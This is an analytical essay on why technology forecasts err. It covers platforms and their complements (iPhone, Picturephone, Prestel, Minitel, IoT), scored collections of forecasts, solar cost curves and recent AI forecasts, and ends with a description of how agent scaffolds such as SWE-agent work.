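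Gurley's $250 billion is close to the 2026 figure, but he explicitly excluded deliveries, which now make up about half of Uber's business. Rides brought in about $83 billion in 2024, a third of his figure. That is still 4.6 times Damodaran's forecast and not far below Damodaran's estimate of the global taxi market in 2014, so Gurley was almost certainly right that the market would grow. His claim about car ownership has much less support. Even if every Uber ride in 2024 had replaced a private car trip, the fares would have equalled only 1.4 per cent of his $6 trillion.

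Damodaran was more accurate about the network effect. Uber sold its Chinese business to a local rival, Didi, in 2016 and its south-east Asian business to another, Grab, in 2018. This is roughly what he would have expected.

The investors who bought in at a $17 billion valuation did well. The blogger Siegler, in *Uber Wasn't Worth $17B. True. It's More Like $150B. And Rising*, puts the company's more recent value at about $150 billion. At Damodaran's 12 per cent a year, $17 billion would have grown to about $53 billion in ten years. The comparison somewhat overstates the early investors' return, because later investors also put in billions and own part of the company.

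Damodaran could have seen public evidence that the old market was the wrong starting point. The interview with the San Francisco figures appeared on 6 June 2014, two days before the date on his valuation. He had reason to be careful with the figures, because they covered only Uber's home city and came from the company's chief executive. Damodaran also admitted that he had only just downloaded the app and had not used it.

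By September 2015, in the slides *The Uber Phenomenon*, he had widened his definition of Uber's market to include deliveries and other logistics. He had also raised his estimate of Uber's eventual market share to 25 per cent and cut his estimate of its profit margin to 25 per cent. He valued the company at $23.4 billion and expected bookings of $155 billion in 2025. Actual bookings that year were around $190 billion.

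### What a forecaster could have known in 2007

A careful forecaster in early 2007 had a good precedent in Japan. The phone company NTT DoCoMo launched i-mode in February 1999, letting its customers use simple web pages on their phones. Outside companies such as banks, newspapers and game makers supplied most of the content through their own sites. DoCoMo added their small monthly charges to the customer's phone bill and kept 9 per cent, which solved the problem of small payments that Metcalfe had worried about on the web. From 2001 customers could also download small programs. The service had more than 20 million users within about two years of its launch and about 47 million by 2007.

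Personal computers had set a precedent. The Apple II went on sale in 1977, mostly to enthusiasts. Two years later a small outside company released VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, which recalculated a whole table of figures when the user changed one of them. Many businesses then bought an Apple II just to run it.

Other precedents were less encouraging. Phone companies in Europe and Australia had copied i-mode with little success, and the British operator O2 announced it was dropping the service in July 2007, a few weeks after the iPhone went on sale. Palm, Symbian and Windows Mobile devices had run third-party programs for years, and thousands of them were available, but most owners installed few or none. They usually had to find a program on a website, pay for it there and copy it over from a computer.

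A forecaster who compared these cases might have noticed that i-mode in Japan made services easy both to find and to pay for, which most of the disappointing systems did not. That would have been a good reason to give an iPhone store a fair chance of success if Apple opened one. But it would have given little idea of the size of the gain, because i-mode's best-known products were ringtones, games and train timetables.

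A forecaster looking at the first iPhone would not have thought of Uber. The phone didn't have GPS, although the Japanese company KDDI had been selling phones with it since 2001. Most of the parts of such a service were on sale somewhere in 2007, but a forecaster would still have had to think of combining them to order a car.

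## Platforms whose complements did not arrive

Windows Phone is one of many platforms that never got enough complements. Lists of famous underestimates omit such platforms, so anyone who learns from those lists will think that complements nearly always arrive. AT&T's video telephone, the home text services of the early 1980s and the forecast of 50 billion connected devices help correct that impression.

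### AT&T's Picturephone

In 1970 AT&T began selling its Picturephone service to offices in Pittsburgh. The set was a telephone with a black-and-white screen about five inches square. Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. In *When Media Are New* (2010), Carey and Elton report a similar 1960s forecast of one million sets by 1980 and two million by 1985.

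In March 1972 Julius Molnar, an executive at Bell Labs, told his colleagues that Pittsburgh had eight paying videophone customers with 30 sets between them. Chicago had 46 customers with 166 sets, after a sales campaign that included a 50 per cent discount. Utley quotes the speech in *The Perils Of Market Research*. Other counts differ, partly because some are of customers and some are of sets. Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* gives 100 subscribers nationwide in 1973. AT&T stopped trying to market the service nationally that year.

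Picturephone service cost $160 a month plus a charge per minute, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*. Subscribers could make video calls only to each other, and there was no long-distance service, so a Pittsburgh customer in early 1972 could see only seven other customers.

A made-up example shows why such a service can stay small. Suppose a firm would pay $400 a month to see everyone it regularly telephones, and proportionately less to see only some of them. If a share s of those people have sets, the service is worth $400 × s a month to the firm. At a price of $160 a month, the firm should subscribe only if s is above 40 per cent. Each firm that joins raises s for the others, so the service grows by itself above this threshold, called the critical mass, and loses subscribers below it. A half-price offer like the one in Chicago lowers the critical mass to 20 per cent,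 which is still far more than 46 customers could provide in a large city.

A trial in Phoenix, Arizona, avoided the problem by equipping a whole group at once. AT&T and a government agency installed sets in courts, probation offices, the jail and the public defender's office. Lawyers used them to talk to prisoners, and the city wanted to keep paying for the system after the trial. AT&T removed it anyway, because one city's courts were too small a market to support the product.

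People still disagree about whether the Picturephone could have succeeded with more subscribers. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Noll calls it an impressive technical success that the market did not want. Cheaper successors also sold badly, including a $1,500 AT&T model in 1992, which suggests that price wasn't the only obstacle. *Prospects for video telephony* replied that Noll had overstated the case, since people in recent trials had kept using their video phones. As late as 2010, Carey and Elton expected little demand for video in most business meetings, however cheap it became.

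Later events favour the reply to Noll, since people did have a use for video calls once they cost almost nothing and almost everyone was connected. Laptops and smartphones came with cameras, so people owned the equipment before they planned to make a video call. Video calls with family became common in the 2010s, and video meetings became routine for office workers when the pandemic closed offices in 2020.

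AT&T made the opposite mistake with the mobile phone, underestimating demand. According to Utley, the company received a marketing study in the autumn of 1971 that found "no market for mobile phones at any price". Unlike the first Picturephone owner, who could make video calls only once other people had Picturephones, the first mobile phone owner could call every ordinary telephone in the country.

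### Prestel and Viewtron

Videotex services sent pages of text over a telephone line to a screen in the user's home or office. The first was Prestel, which the British Post Office opened in September 1979. Forecasters had talked of 100,000 customers by 1980. *The Viability of Viewdata as a Mass Medium* (Davenport, 2023) puts the actual number at 10,000, and Time puts it at 6,000. Prestel's director hoped for a million sets by 1984, but customers had bought only about 24,000, including 20,000 for businesses, according to Davenport.

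Prestel's content providers, television makers and potential customers were all waiting for somebody else to invest first. Outside firms did supply some content, and the service had 739 information providers in 1983, or roughly one for every 30 sets. But each provider paid BT about £5,000 a year plus £5 for every page, and few people would see the result, so many pages stayed empty, out of date or full of advertising. Television makers were slow to build the special sets, having just invested in another text service. Households had to buy a £200 adaptor or a new television costing at least £450, then pay for the subscription, the telephone call and some of the pages.

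BT could have learned most of this before the launch. It gave free sets to 1,550 volunteers for six months and asked whether they would pay to keep them. Only about a quarter of households thought they might, compared with 52 per cent of businesses, and 78 per cent of households considered Prestel an expensive luxury. But the interviews ended in June 1979, and BT launched the service that September, before the analysis was ready. Researchers were still writing up results in 1981.

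The American newspaper company Knight-Ridder launched Viewtron in October 1983 and closed it in March 1986. Viewtron lost $50 million in that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Old Demons at Bay*. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986) reported that Viewtron had only about 3,000 subscribers until its last six months, when the number rose above 20,000. By then it had begun targeting people who already owned a personal computer, which probably explains much of the late growth.

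Even those customers needed a modem to connect the computer to a telephone line. Americans had about 12 million home computers in 1986 but only about a million modems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service*. Gateway, a rival service, covered an area with at most 6 per cent of the modem owners, or about 60,000 possible customers.

Carey and Elton collected six forecasts from the early and mid-1980s for American videotex in 1990. The median forecast was about 9 million households, and the actual number was about 1 million. The consultancy Booz Allen also predicted that electronic retailing would be worth $50 to $60 billion by the mid-1990s. According to Poynter (2003), American online shopping did not reach $70 billion until about 2003. Booz Allen was right that people would shop from home on a screen, but they did so on the web, nearly a decade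 later than it expected.

### France's Minitel

France, which had about the same population as Britain, opened its own videotex system, Télétel, in 1982. Most people called it Minitel, after the terminal. The state telephone administration had distributed 1.9 million terminals by October 1985 and 5.1 million by October 1989, according to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998).

| | Prestel | Minitel |
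|---|---|---|
| Terminal for a household | £200 adaptor, or a television from £450 | Free |
| Subscription | £6.50 a quarter | None |
| Main attraction at launch | Pages of information, reached through menus | National telephone directory, searchable by name |
| Payment for outside services | By the page, through BT | By the minute, on the telephone bill |
| Sets or terminals | 24,000 (1984) | 1.9 million (1985) |
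| Outside suppliers | 739 providers (1983) | 1,889 services (1985) |

The electronic directory gave people a reason to switch on their Minitel terminals, and 85 per cent of users consulted it in a given month in 1988. The Kiosque billing system let them try outside services without a password or subscription. The telephone administration collected the money and passed on the provider's share. Setting up a service cost as little as 100,000 francs. Chat services, many of them sexual, soon accounted for nearly half of consumer calls, though the government had planned the system mainly as a source of information.

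Free terminals inflate the number of users, since people could take one without much interest in using it. In 1989 the average terminal was in use for about 20 minutes a week, including time spent on the directory. But there was real demand, because people paid for most of that time, at roughly a franc a minute for the main consumer services.

Minitel and the videotex systems that failed in other countries are the closest historical example of the same platform with and without its complements. In *From Information to Communication*, Feenberg argues that Minitel used no technology that was unavailable in those countries, and credits its success to "social inventions" instead. He is mostly right, but Minitel's directory search tolerated misspellings, whereas BT had rejected keyword search for its own videotex service as too expensive and complex.

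Under the distinction used for mobile phones, the free terminal was a price cut, while the directory and outside services were complements. France provided all of them together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Billing probably mattered less than people often assume, because BT also collected money for its providers, though charging by the minute suited chat much better than charging by the page.

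The countries also differed in other ways:

- France had just rebuilt its telephone network, and the share of homes with a telephone rose from 74 per cent in 1981 to 95 per cent in 1989.
- Minitel opened three years after Prestel, so its designers could learn from Prestel's mistakes.
- A Minitel had its own screen, while Prestel usually took over the family television.
- The French government later required people to use Minitel for some tasks, such as registering at a university, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*.
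- In the United States, antitrust rulings kept telephone and computer companies from combining their technologies, and regulators set no standard for terminals, as Feenberg notes.

It is also unclear whether Minitel was worth the money. In 1989 a government inspector reported that it was not breaking even. The minister responsible, Paul Quilès, replied that it had added about 5 billion francs to the economy in 1988. His total included the extra revenue of the firms that made the terminals, and some of that revenue must have come from the state's own spending.

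### Fifty billion connected devices

In February 2010 Hans Vestberg, head of the network equipment maker Ericsson, predicted that the world would have 50 billion connected devices by 2020, as Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010) reported. A month later, in Fortune's *Ericsson CEO* (2010), he imagined pacemakers, cash registers and electricity meters sending a steady stream of data to computers. Dave Evans of Cisco, another network equipment maker, published the same number in 2011. IBM predicted a trillion devices in 2012, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things*.

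Ericsson already had its platform, the mobile network, which had 4.6 billion subscriptions in 2010. Its forecast of 50 billion devices consisted mostly of complements that other companies would have to build. The forecast counted everything from phones and televisions to tractors, and about 20 billion of the devices were machines with their own mobile connection, according to Hunn in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*. Ericsson later removed nearly all of those machines from its forecast.

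The number of devices in 2020 depends on what one counts. Cisco's *Sizes, Shapes and Screens, Oh My* gives 16.3 billion for 2015 and forecasts 26.3 billion for 2020. Ericsson had by then cut its own forecast from 50 billion to 26 billion, as Total Telecom's *Ericsson in U-turn over 50bn connected devices prediction* reported. If the true figure was between 16 and 26 billion, Ericsson's original forecast was two to three times the true figure. Eseye, which sells connections for such devices, put the total at only about 9 billion, according to Digitalisation World's *41 billion missing IoT devices*. Eseye must have used a narrower definition, because Cisco had counted far more devices five years earlier.

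IoT M2M Council's *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?* stresses that Vestberg had called the number a "vision". That partly excuses him, but other companies repeated the number as a forecast for years. Hatton (2020), in *The Internet of Things Myth part 1*, blames the belief that everything would and should be connected. Connecting an electricity meter saves the power company a visit, but connecting a toaster has little benefit. Every connected device needs a radio, a network connection and software that does something useful with the data, and somebody has to decide that the result is worth the cost.

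### When complements arrive

The table compares these platforms with the earlier successes.

| Platform | Who paid for the first complements | Useful without them? | Could outsiders build freely? | Did complements arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory motors | Mostly factory owners | Yes, in place of steam engines | Yes | Yes, over decades |
| The web | Universities, public bodies and new companies | Yes, for sharing documents | Yes | Yes |
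| iPhone | Outside developers, with Apple's tools | Yes | With Apple's approval | Yes |
| Minitel | The French state | Hardly | With state approval | Yes |
| Prestel | Information providers, who also paid BT | Hardly | Yes, for a fee | Many, but often poor |
| Picturephone | AT&T, in trials | Only for ordinary calls | It mainly lacked users | No |
| Mobile networks for connected devices | Makers and buyers of each device | Yes, for phones | Largely | Far fewer than forecast |

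A platform that is useful on its own can sell before its complements exist. Factory owners bought electric motors to replace steam engines and discovered better layouts later, and people bought the first iPhone before it had an app store. Minitel had little use of its own, but the French state could afford to supply the directory and subsidise the system for years. Prestel and the Picturephone had neither much use of their own nor that kind of support.

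Letting developers offer services without approval seems to matter less at the start. BT accepted almost anyone who paid its fees, while Apple approved each app and the French authorities approved each Kiosque service. *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* reports that French approval was relatively easy to get. Control may do more harm later. The OECD concluded that Minitel's closed standards made it slow to adopt new technology, and the web eventually overtook it.

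None of these conditions guarantees success. Windows Phone was a good phone, but customers and developers already had better alternatives. With so few cases, it is also easy to find a pattern after the fact.

Forecasters could have checked most of these signs in advance. AT&T knew the price of a Picturephone and how few people a new subscriber could call by video. BT knew what a Prestel set cost and could have waited for the results of its own trial. Newspaper companies could have checked how many people had modems, and in 2010 anyone could have asked who would pay to connect a cash register. Forecasters would have found it much harder to predict that Minitel would succeed largely because of chat, or that video calls would succeed forty years after the Picturephone.

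### Which way the error goes

Forecasts that leave out complements are much too low only if complements tend to arrive. In the earlier example with complements A and B, ignoring both caused little error when each had only a one-in-ten chance of arriving.

Forecasters may also leave complements out more often when a platform is useful without them. Someone valuing an electric motor in 1890 could ignore complements, because a motor that turned an old line shaft already had a market. But nobody could expect a million homes to buy Prestel without assuming that it would offer pages worth reading. We would therefore expect forecasts to be too low more often for platforms that are useful alone, and too high more often for the rest. Most of the cases here fit, but Windows Phone was useful alone and forecasters still overestimated it tenfold.

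## Whether technology forecasts are usually too low

The forecasts discussed so far were all remembered, usually because they were badly wrong or concerned a famous product. Collections in which researchers scored every forecast, including the dull ones, are a better test of whether forecasts are usually too low. Most of these collections suggest that forecasts are usually too high. The most common error in them is predicting a technology that never arrived or arrived many years late.

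### Collections scored in full

Forecasts of new markets have a particularly poor record. In the mid-1980s Conrad Berenson and Steven Schnaars reviewed a sample of technology forecasts from the previous twenty years. Fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* reported that Schnaars's book *Megamistakes* (1989) put the success rate at about 20 per cent, and many of the failed forecasts were too optimistic. Berenson and Schnaars thought the forecasters had been "enamored of the underlying technologies" and had neglected the customers. Forecasters made the same mistake with the Picturephone and videotex.

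Some of the apparent failures were technologies that succeeded later than forecast. *Quote dump for Megamistakes* describes the fax machine, which took about twenty years to justify its promoters' optimism. Sales reached nearly 300,000 machines in 1987, after large price cuts. Schnaars credits the balance of price and performance, but a fax machine is also useless until other people have one, so a network effect probably contributed to the delay.

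The best-known list of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. They named a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurdity). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

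In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that about 45 of the hundred forecasts were accurate. Those for business computing and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best, and the one for human hibernation was among the worst. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were accurate, compared with no more than about 50 per cent in any other field.

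Kahn and Wiener had expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the claims that these innovations were highly likely. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 to come true, twice as many as did. They mostly predicted too much. Kay (1998) points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

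Albright's eight judges differed greatly in how many of the hundred forecasts they thought had come true. Futurists rate their own records more favourably. According to the futurist blog Hinesight, its author and colleagues were about 67 per cent accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent.

Military forecasts seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 statements about 2020 from works written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, with partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information scored 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65.

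However, the scoring rule was generous. A technology counted if one developed country had built and tested a complete system, whether or not any army used it. A forecast of the Picturephone would have been a complete success under that rule, since AT&T built a working one.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical change, and experts did no better than anyone else. This is directly relevant to complements because a technology's effects depend largely on what other people build around it and how they use it.

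People did think about the effects a new technology might have. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected early predictions about the telephone in his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*. According to Elon University, people expected it to help democracy, let workers leave the cities, change marketing and alter how countries fought wars. Some journalists and reformers expected it to defeat crime, though the telephone's developers and law enforcement experts made no such claim. Pool's evidence suggests that people commonly made long lists of possible uses but had difficulty telling the good ideas from the bad.

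### Errors that a list cannot show

Most of these studies start with a list of predicted inventions and check which ones arrived, so they easily find overestimates but hardly any underestimates. In a made-up example, a forecaster lists 100 inventions, 45 arrive, and so do 80 important ones not on the list. The scorer reports 55 errors, all of them too optimistic, although the forecaster missed more inventions than they wrongly predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that leaving out such surprises is perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

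A better method is to have forecasters say yes or no to a fixed set of possibilities. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters considered 18 possible developments and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were correct. Vague forecasts can't be scored by any method. When the blogger Dan Luu reviewed well-known futurists, he found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score.

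An invention also counts the same on a list whether it turns out to be worth a million dollars or a trillion. One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list was cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". They had named optical fibre, the laser's most valuable complement, fourteen years before the telecommunications book that Rosenberg noticed had omitted it. Their entry shows that some people could foresee the combination by then, but not whether they had any idea of its value.

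Dates are a fairer test of whether forecasts err in one direction, because an event can come earlier or later than predicted. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Carie Mullins, a co-author, extended the work in a study for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) repeats that study's warning about forecasts without dates or measures.

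The largest review is Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. It covers 16 documents that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population. If somebody made a forecast in year m that an event would happen in year f, and it actually happened in year a, the forecast succeeded when

|a − f| ≤ 0.3 × (f − m).

A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 counted as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37 per cent) succeeded. Mullins calculated that random guesses would have succeeded 21 per cent of the time.

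Across all subjects, early and late errors roughly balanced. But this considerably understates how optimistic the forecasts were, because the comparison includes only events that happened, which were 236 of the 423 forecasts in the final analysis. Many of the other 187 must have been too optimistic, though some concerned populations or economies and could have missed in either direction.

Nearly all the expert forecasts in the analysis came from a 1964 study at RAND, a research organisation. Only 19 of the 58 had come true at all, and those came true about six years earlier than predicted, on average. Part of that six-year gap may come from misreading the forecasts. One forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but armies had used the bazooka since 1942.

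Forecasts of quantities can also be too high or too low. The US Federal Aviation Administration office that licenses rocket launches repeatedly predicted too many, according to New Space Economy's *FAA's Problem of Overestimated Launch Demand Forecasts, 1995–2017* (2026). The office also has a legal duty to promote the industry, which gives it a reason to lean towards high numbers but doesn't prove that it exaggerated on purpose.

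### Why the famous mistakes are underestimates

Optimism is common, yet the best-known forecasting errors are dismissals of the telephone, the computer and the iPhone. One reason is selection. A man who turned down the telephone makes a good story because everyone knows the telephone, while few people want to read about an overly optimistic forecast for home videotex.

Selection can also make forecasts look too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions" about AI. Of the five resolved by August 2026, four had failed, all because they were too high. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. More systematic scoring of AI forecasts from the same period found that most were too low. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so a list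 of them will contain many that were too high.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because people who know an outcome find it hard to imagine that they wouldn't have expected it. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the fault-tree experiments, showed this in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who had been told how the war ended judged that ending to have been more likely than readers who hadn't been told. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) criticizes William Orton, the president of Western Union who refused Bell's patents, but acknowledges that anyone might have made the same mistake. To judge Orton fairly, we would also need to know how many worthless patents he turned down.

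Some of the famous quotations may not be real. The quotation list *Calibrated Forecasts* dates Thomas Watson's remark about a world market for five computers to 1943 but gives no source. The remark may be a garbled version of what his son told IBM's shareholders in 1953, which was that the company had expected five orders for a new computer on a sales trip and got eighteen.

Bill Gates supposedly underestimated how much memory computers would need, saying in 1981 that 640 kilobytes should be enough for anybody. Scientific American found no evidence that he said this, and Gates denies it. The magazine instead lists several real mistakes by Gates, including two overestimates: his predictions that spam would be solved within two years and that tablets would become America's most popular kind of PC within five years.

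Andrew Odlyzko, who debunked the claims about internet traffic, agrees in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that most technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but he lists computers and wireless phones as exceptions.

### Solar power and falling costs

Energy is another exception. Wagenvoort (2026) writes in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most critical to replacing fossil fuels. The best-known case is solar power. For years the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published scenarios in which annual solar installations stayed roughly at their recent level, but actual installations kept growing. The agency says its scenarios show what would follow from particular policies and are not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

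The main reason for the error was the falling cost of panels, which has tended to drop by about a fifth each time the total number ever made doubles. After d doublings, a panel that once cost C₀ costs

C = C₀ × 0.8^d.

Suppose the world has 100 units of solar capacity. If it adds 20 units a year, it has 300 after ten years. That is 1.6 doublings, which cuts the cost by 30 per cent. If capacity instead grows by 30 per cent a year, it reaches about 1,380 units, or 3.8 doublings, and the cost falls by 57 per cent. People then install more because panels are cheaper, so a forecaster who assumes too little growth will also expect prices to stay too high.

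Solar power could grow this much without a new use because the panels fed electricity into grids that already served homes and factories. Batteries complement solar and matter more as its share of electricity grows. But most of the early error came from forecasters failing to predict the fall in price, as it did for the mobile phone.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts that he and others had made over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated the results most. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low, and those of AI company leaders were slightly too high.

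The largest misses were in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of them by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

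Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent, someone who adds 2 points at each step expects 10 per cent three steps later, but a score that keeps doubling reaches 32 per cent.

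Some people did predict the early progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. They were not a typical group, since they had signed up through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

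These mathematics forecasts were too low mostly because forecasters expected the models themselves to improve more slowly than they did. That is an error about performance, like the one about the gas turbine. Forecasts of agent benchmark scores are harder to classify because those scores also depend on the software around the model.

Revenue is a measure of deployment. Epoch AI's forecasters expected the combined revenue of three leading AI companies to reach an annual rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd found they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

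AI companies differ in how they count sales through partners. If a customer pays a partner $100 and the partner keeps $20, the AI company may record either $100 or $80 as revenue. This difference could change the month in which the two companies passed $90 billion, but it is much less likely to explain why revenue at the end of 2025 was nearly double the forecast.

Forecasts were more accurate for outcomes that depended more on complements. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Large effects would require firms to reorganise their work, which took decades with electric motors. People expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, fairly close to the actual figure of 5.7 per cent. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the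 country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. These results therefore provide little evidence that leaving out complements caused the underestimates.

Not every AI forecast was too low. AI 2027 is a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later revised this to 75 per cent. But its revenue forecast was too low. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

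We should be careful about generalising from Todd's results. The forecasts cover one field over a short period. When progress in a field speeds up, nearly everyone's forecasts turn out too low, so a hundred low forecasts should count as closer to one piece of evidence than a hundred.

### Differences by field and time span

Technology forecasts are not usually too low. The direction of the error depends on the field, and the likely causes differ too.

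| Field | Period | Usual direction | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New consumer and business markets | 1960s to 1980s | Too high | Forecasters neglected customers |
| Materials, transport and medicines | 1967 to 2000 | Too high | Progress slowed |
| Electronics | 1967 to 2000 | Too low | Steady improvement and falling cost |
| US rocket launches | 1995 to 2017 | Too high | Perhaps the duty to promote the industry |
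| Solar power | 2000s and 2010s | Too low | Falling cost |
| AI test scores and revenue | 2025 to 2026 | Mostly too low | Models improved faster than expected |

Forecasters have been most accurate about computing and communications, though they sometimes underestimated the pace of change there too. Albright suggests that by 1967 computers were already improving and getting cheaper steadily enough for forecasters to project the trends forward. Mullins's results support this, since forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those based on expert opinion. Forecasts about the economy did worst of the six subjects Mullins compared, succeeding 18 per cent of the time.

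The evidence on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate is mixed. Kott and Perconti report that in the review by Fye et al., about 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones. Mullins found almost no difference in success rates between forecasts of ten years and those of more than twenty. But her rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so similar success rates still mean larger errors in years for the longer forecasts.

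Mullins's data also allow a rough test of Amara's law, the idea that people expect too much in the short run and too little in the long run. If the law applied to dates, events would come later than predicted in shorter forecasts and earlier in longer ones. Mullins plotted the errors against forecast length and found no such trend. The test is limited, because all the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead and she measured when things happened, not how much they were worth. Todd's results don't fit the law either, since most of the AI forecasts were too low within 18 months.

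## Language models before and after tools were added

A forecast of an AI test score can be wrong about the model, the software around it or both. A bare language model, meaning one used without tools, memory or repeated attempts, only receives text and returns text. It can suggest a fix for a faulty program, but it can't open the program's files or check whether the fix worked. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) note in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that bare models are poorly suited to long tasks and to trial and error.

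A scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software that gives a model tools, manages its input and controls when it stops. An agent is a model running inside a scaffold that lets it take a series of actions. The scaffold is a complement to the model, and outside developers can build one without retraining the model.

### One repair, step by step

A scaffold can be short. The central loop of mini-SWE-agent takes about 100 lines of code, according to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025). It prompts the model for a command, runs the command, returns the output and repeats.

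SWE-agent, an earlier and more elaborate scaffold, uses the same kind of loop. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, show part of a repair to a 3,093-line file that solves equations in whole numbers. A complete repair would go roughly like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model a description of the bug, some instructions and a list of commands.
2. The model replies with a little reasoning and one command, such as a request to open the file at a certain line.
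3. The scaffold, which is an ordinary program, finds the command in the reply and runs it on a copy of the software.
4. The scaffold adds the output, here a window of up to 100 numbered lines, to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model reasons that the code should first check that all the powers in the equation are the same. It asks to replace lines 404 to 407, and the scaffold makes the change and displays the result.
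6. The model asks to run the software's tests. If one fails, the model receives the error message and can try another change.
7. The loop stops when the model sends a command to submit its work, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on spending or messages.

The model stays the same throughout. Only the text it receives changes, because each reply now includes the results of its earlier commands.

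### The parts of a scaffold

The table lists the main parts of a scaffold, though few scaffolds have all of them. The examples for memory and for calls to other models come from Davidson and colleagues' survey, and the rest come from SWE-agent.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Let the model act | A search command that returns at most 50 results |
| Context management | Limits what the model has to read | The scaffold shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each |
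| Memory | Keeps information for later | An agent playing the game Minecraft saves programs it has written and reuses them |
| Retries | Give the model another attempt | The scaffold asks again if a reply has no valid command |
| Checking | Catches mistakes early | The scaffold rejects an edit that introduces a syntax error |
| Calls to other models | Divide or review the work | A second model rates 100 proposed solutions and submits the best |

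Developers combine these parts in different ways. *SWE-MILE* (2026) contrasts mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, with RepairAgent, which restricts the tools available at each stage. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the bug, repairing it and checking the repair.

### GPT-4 with and without tools

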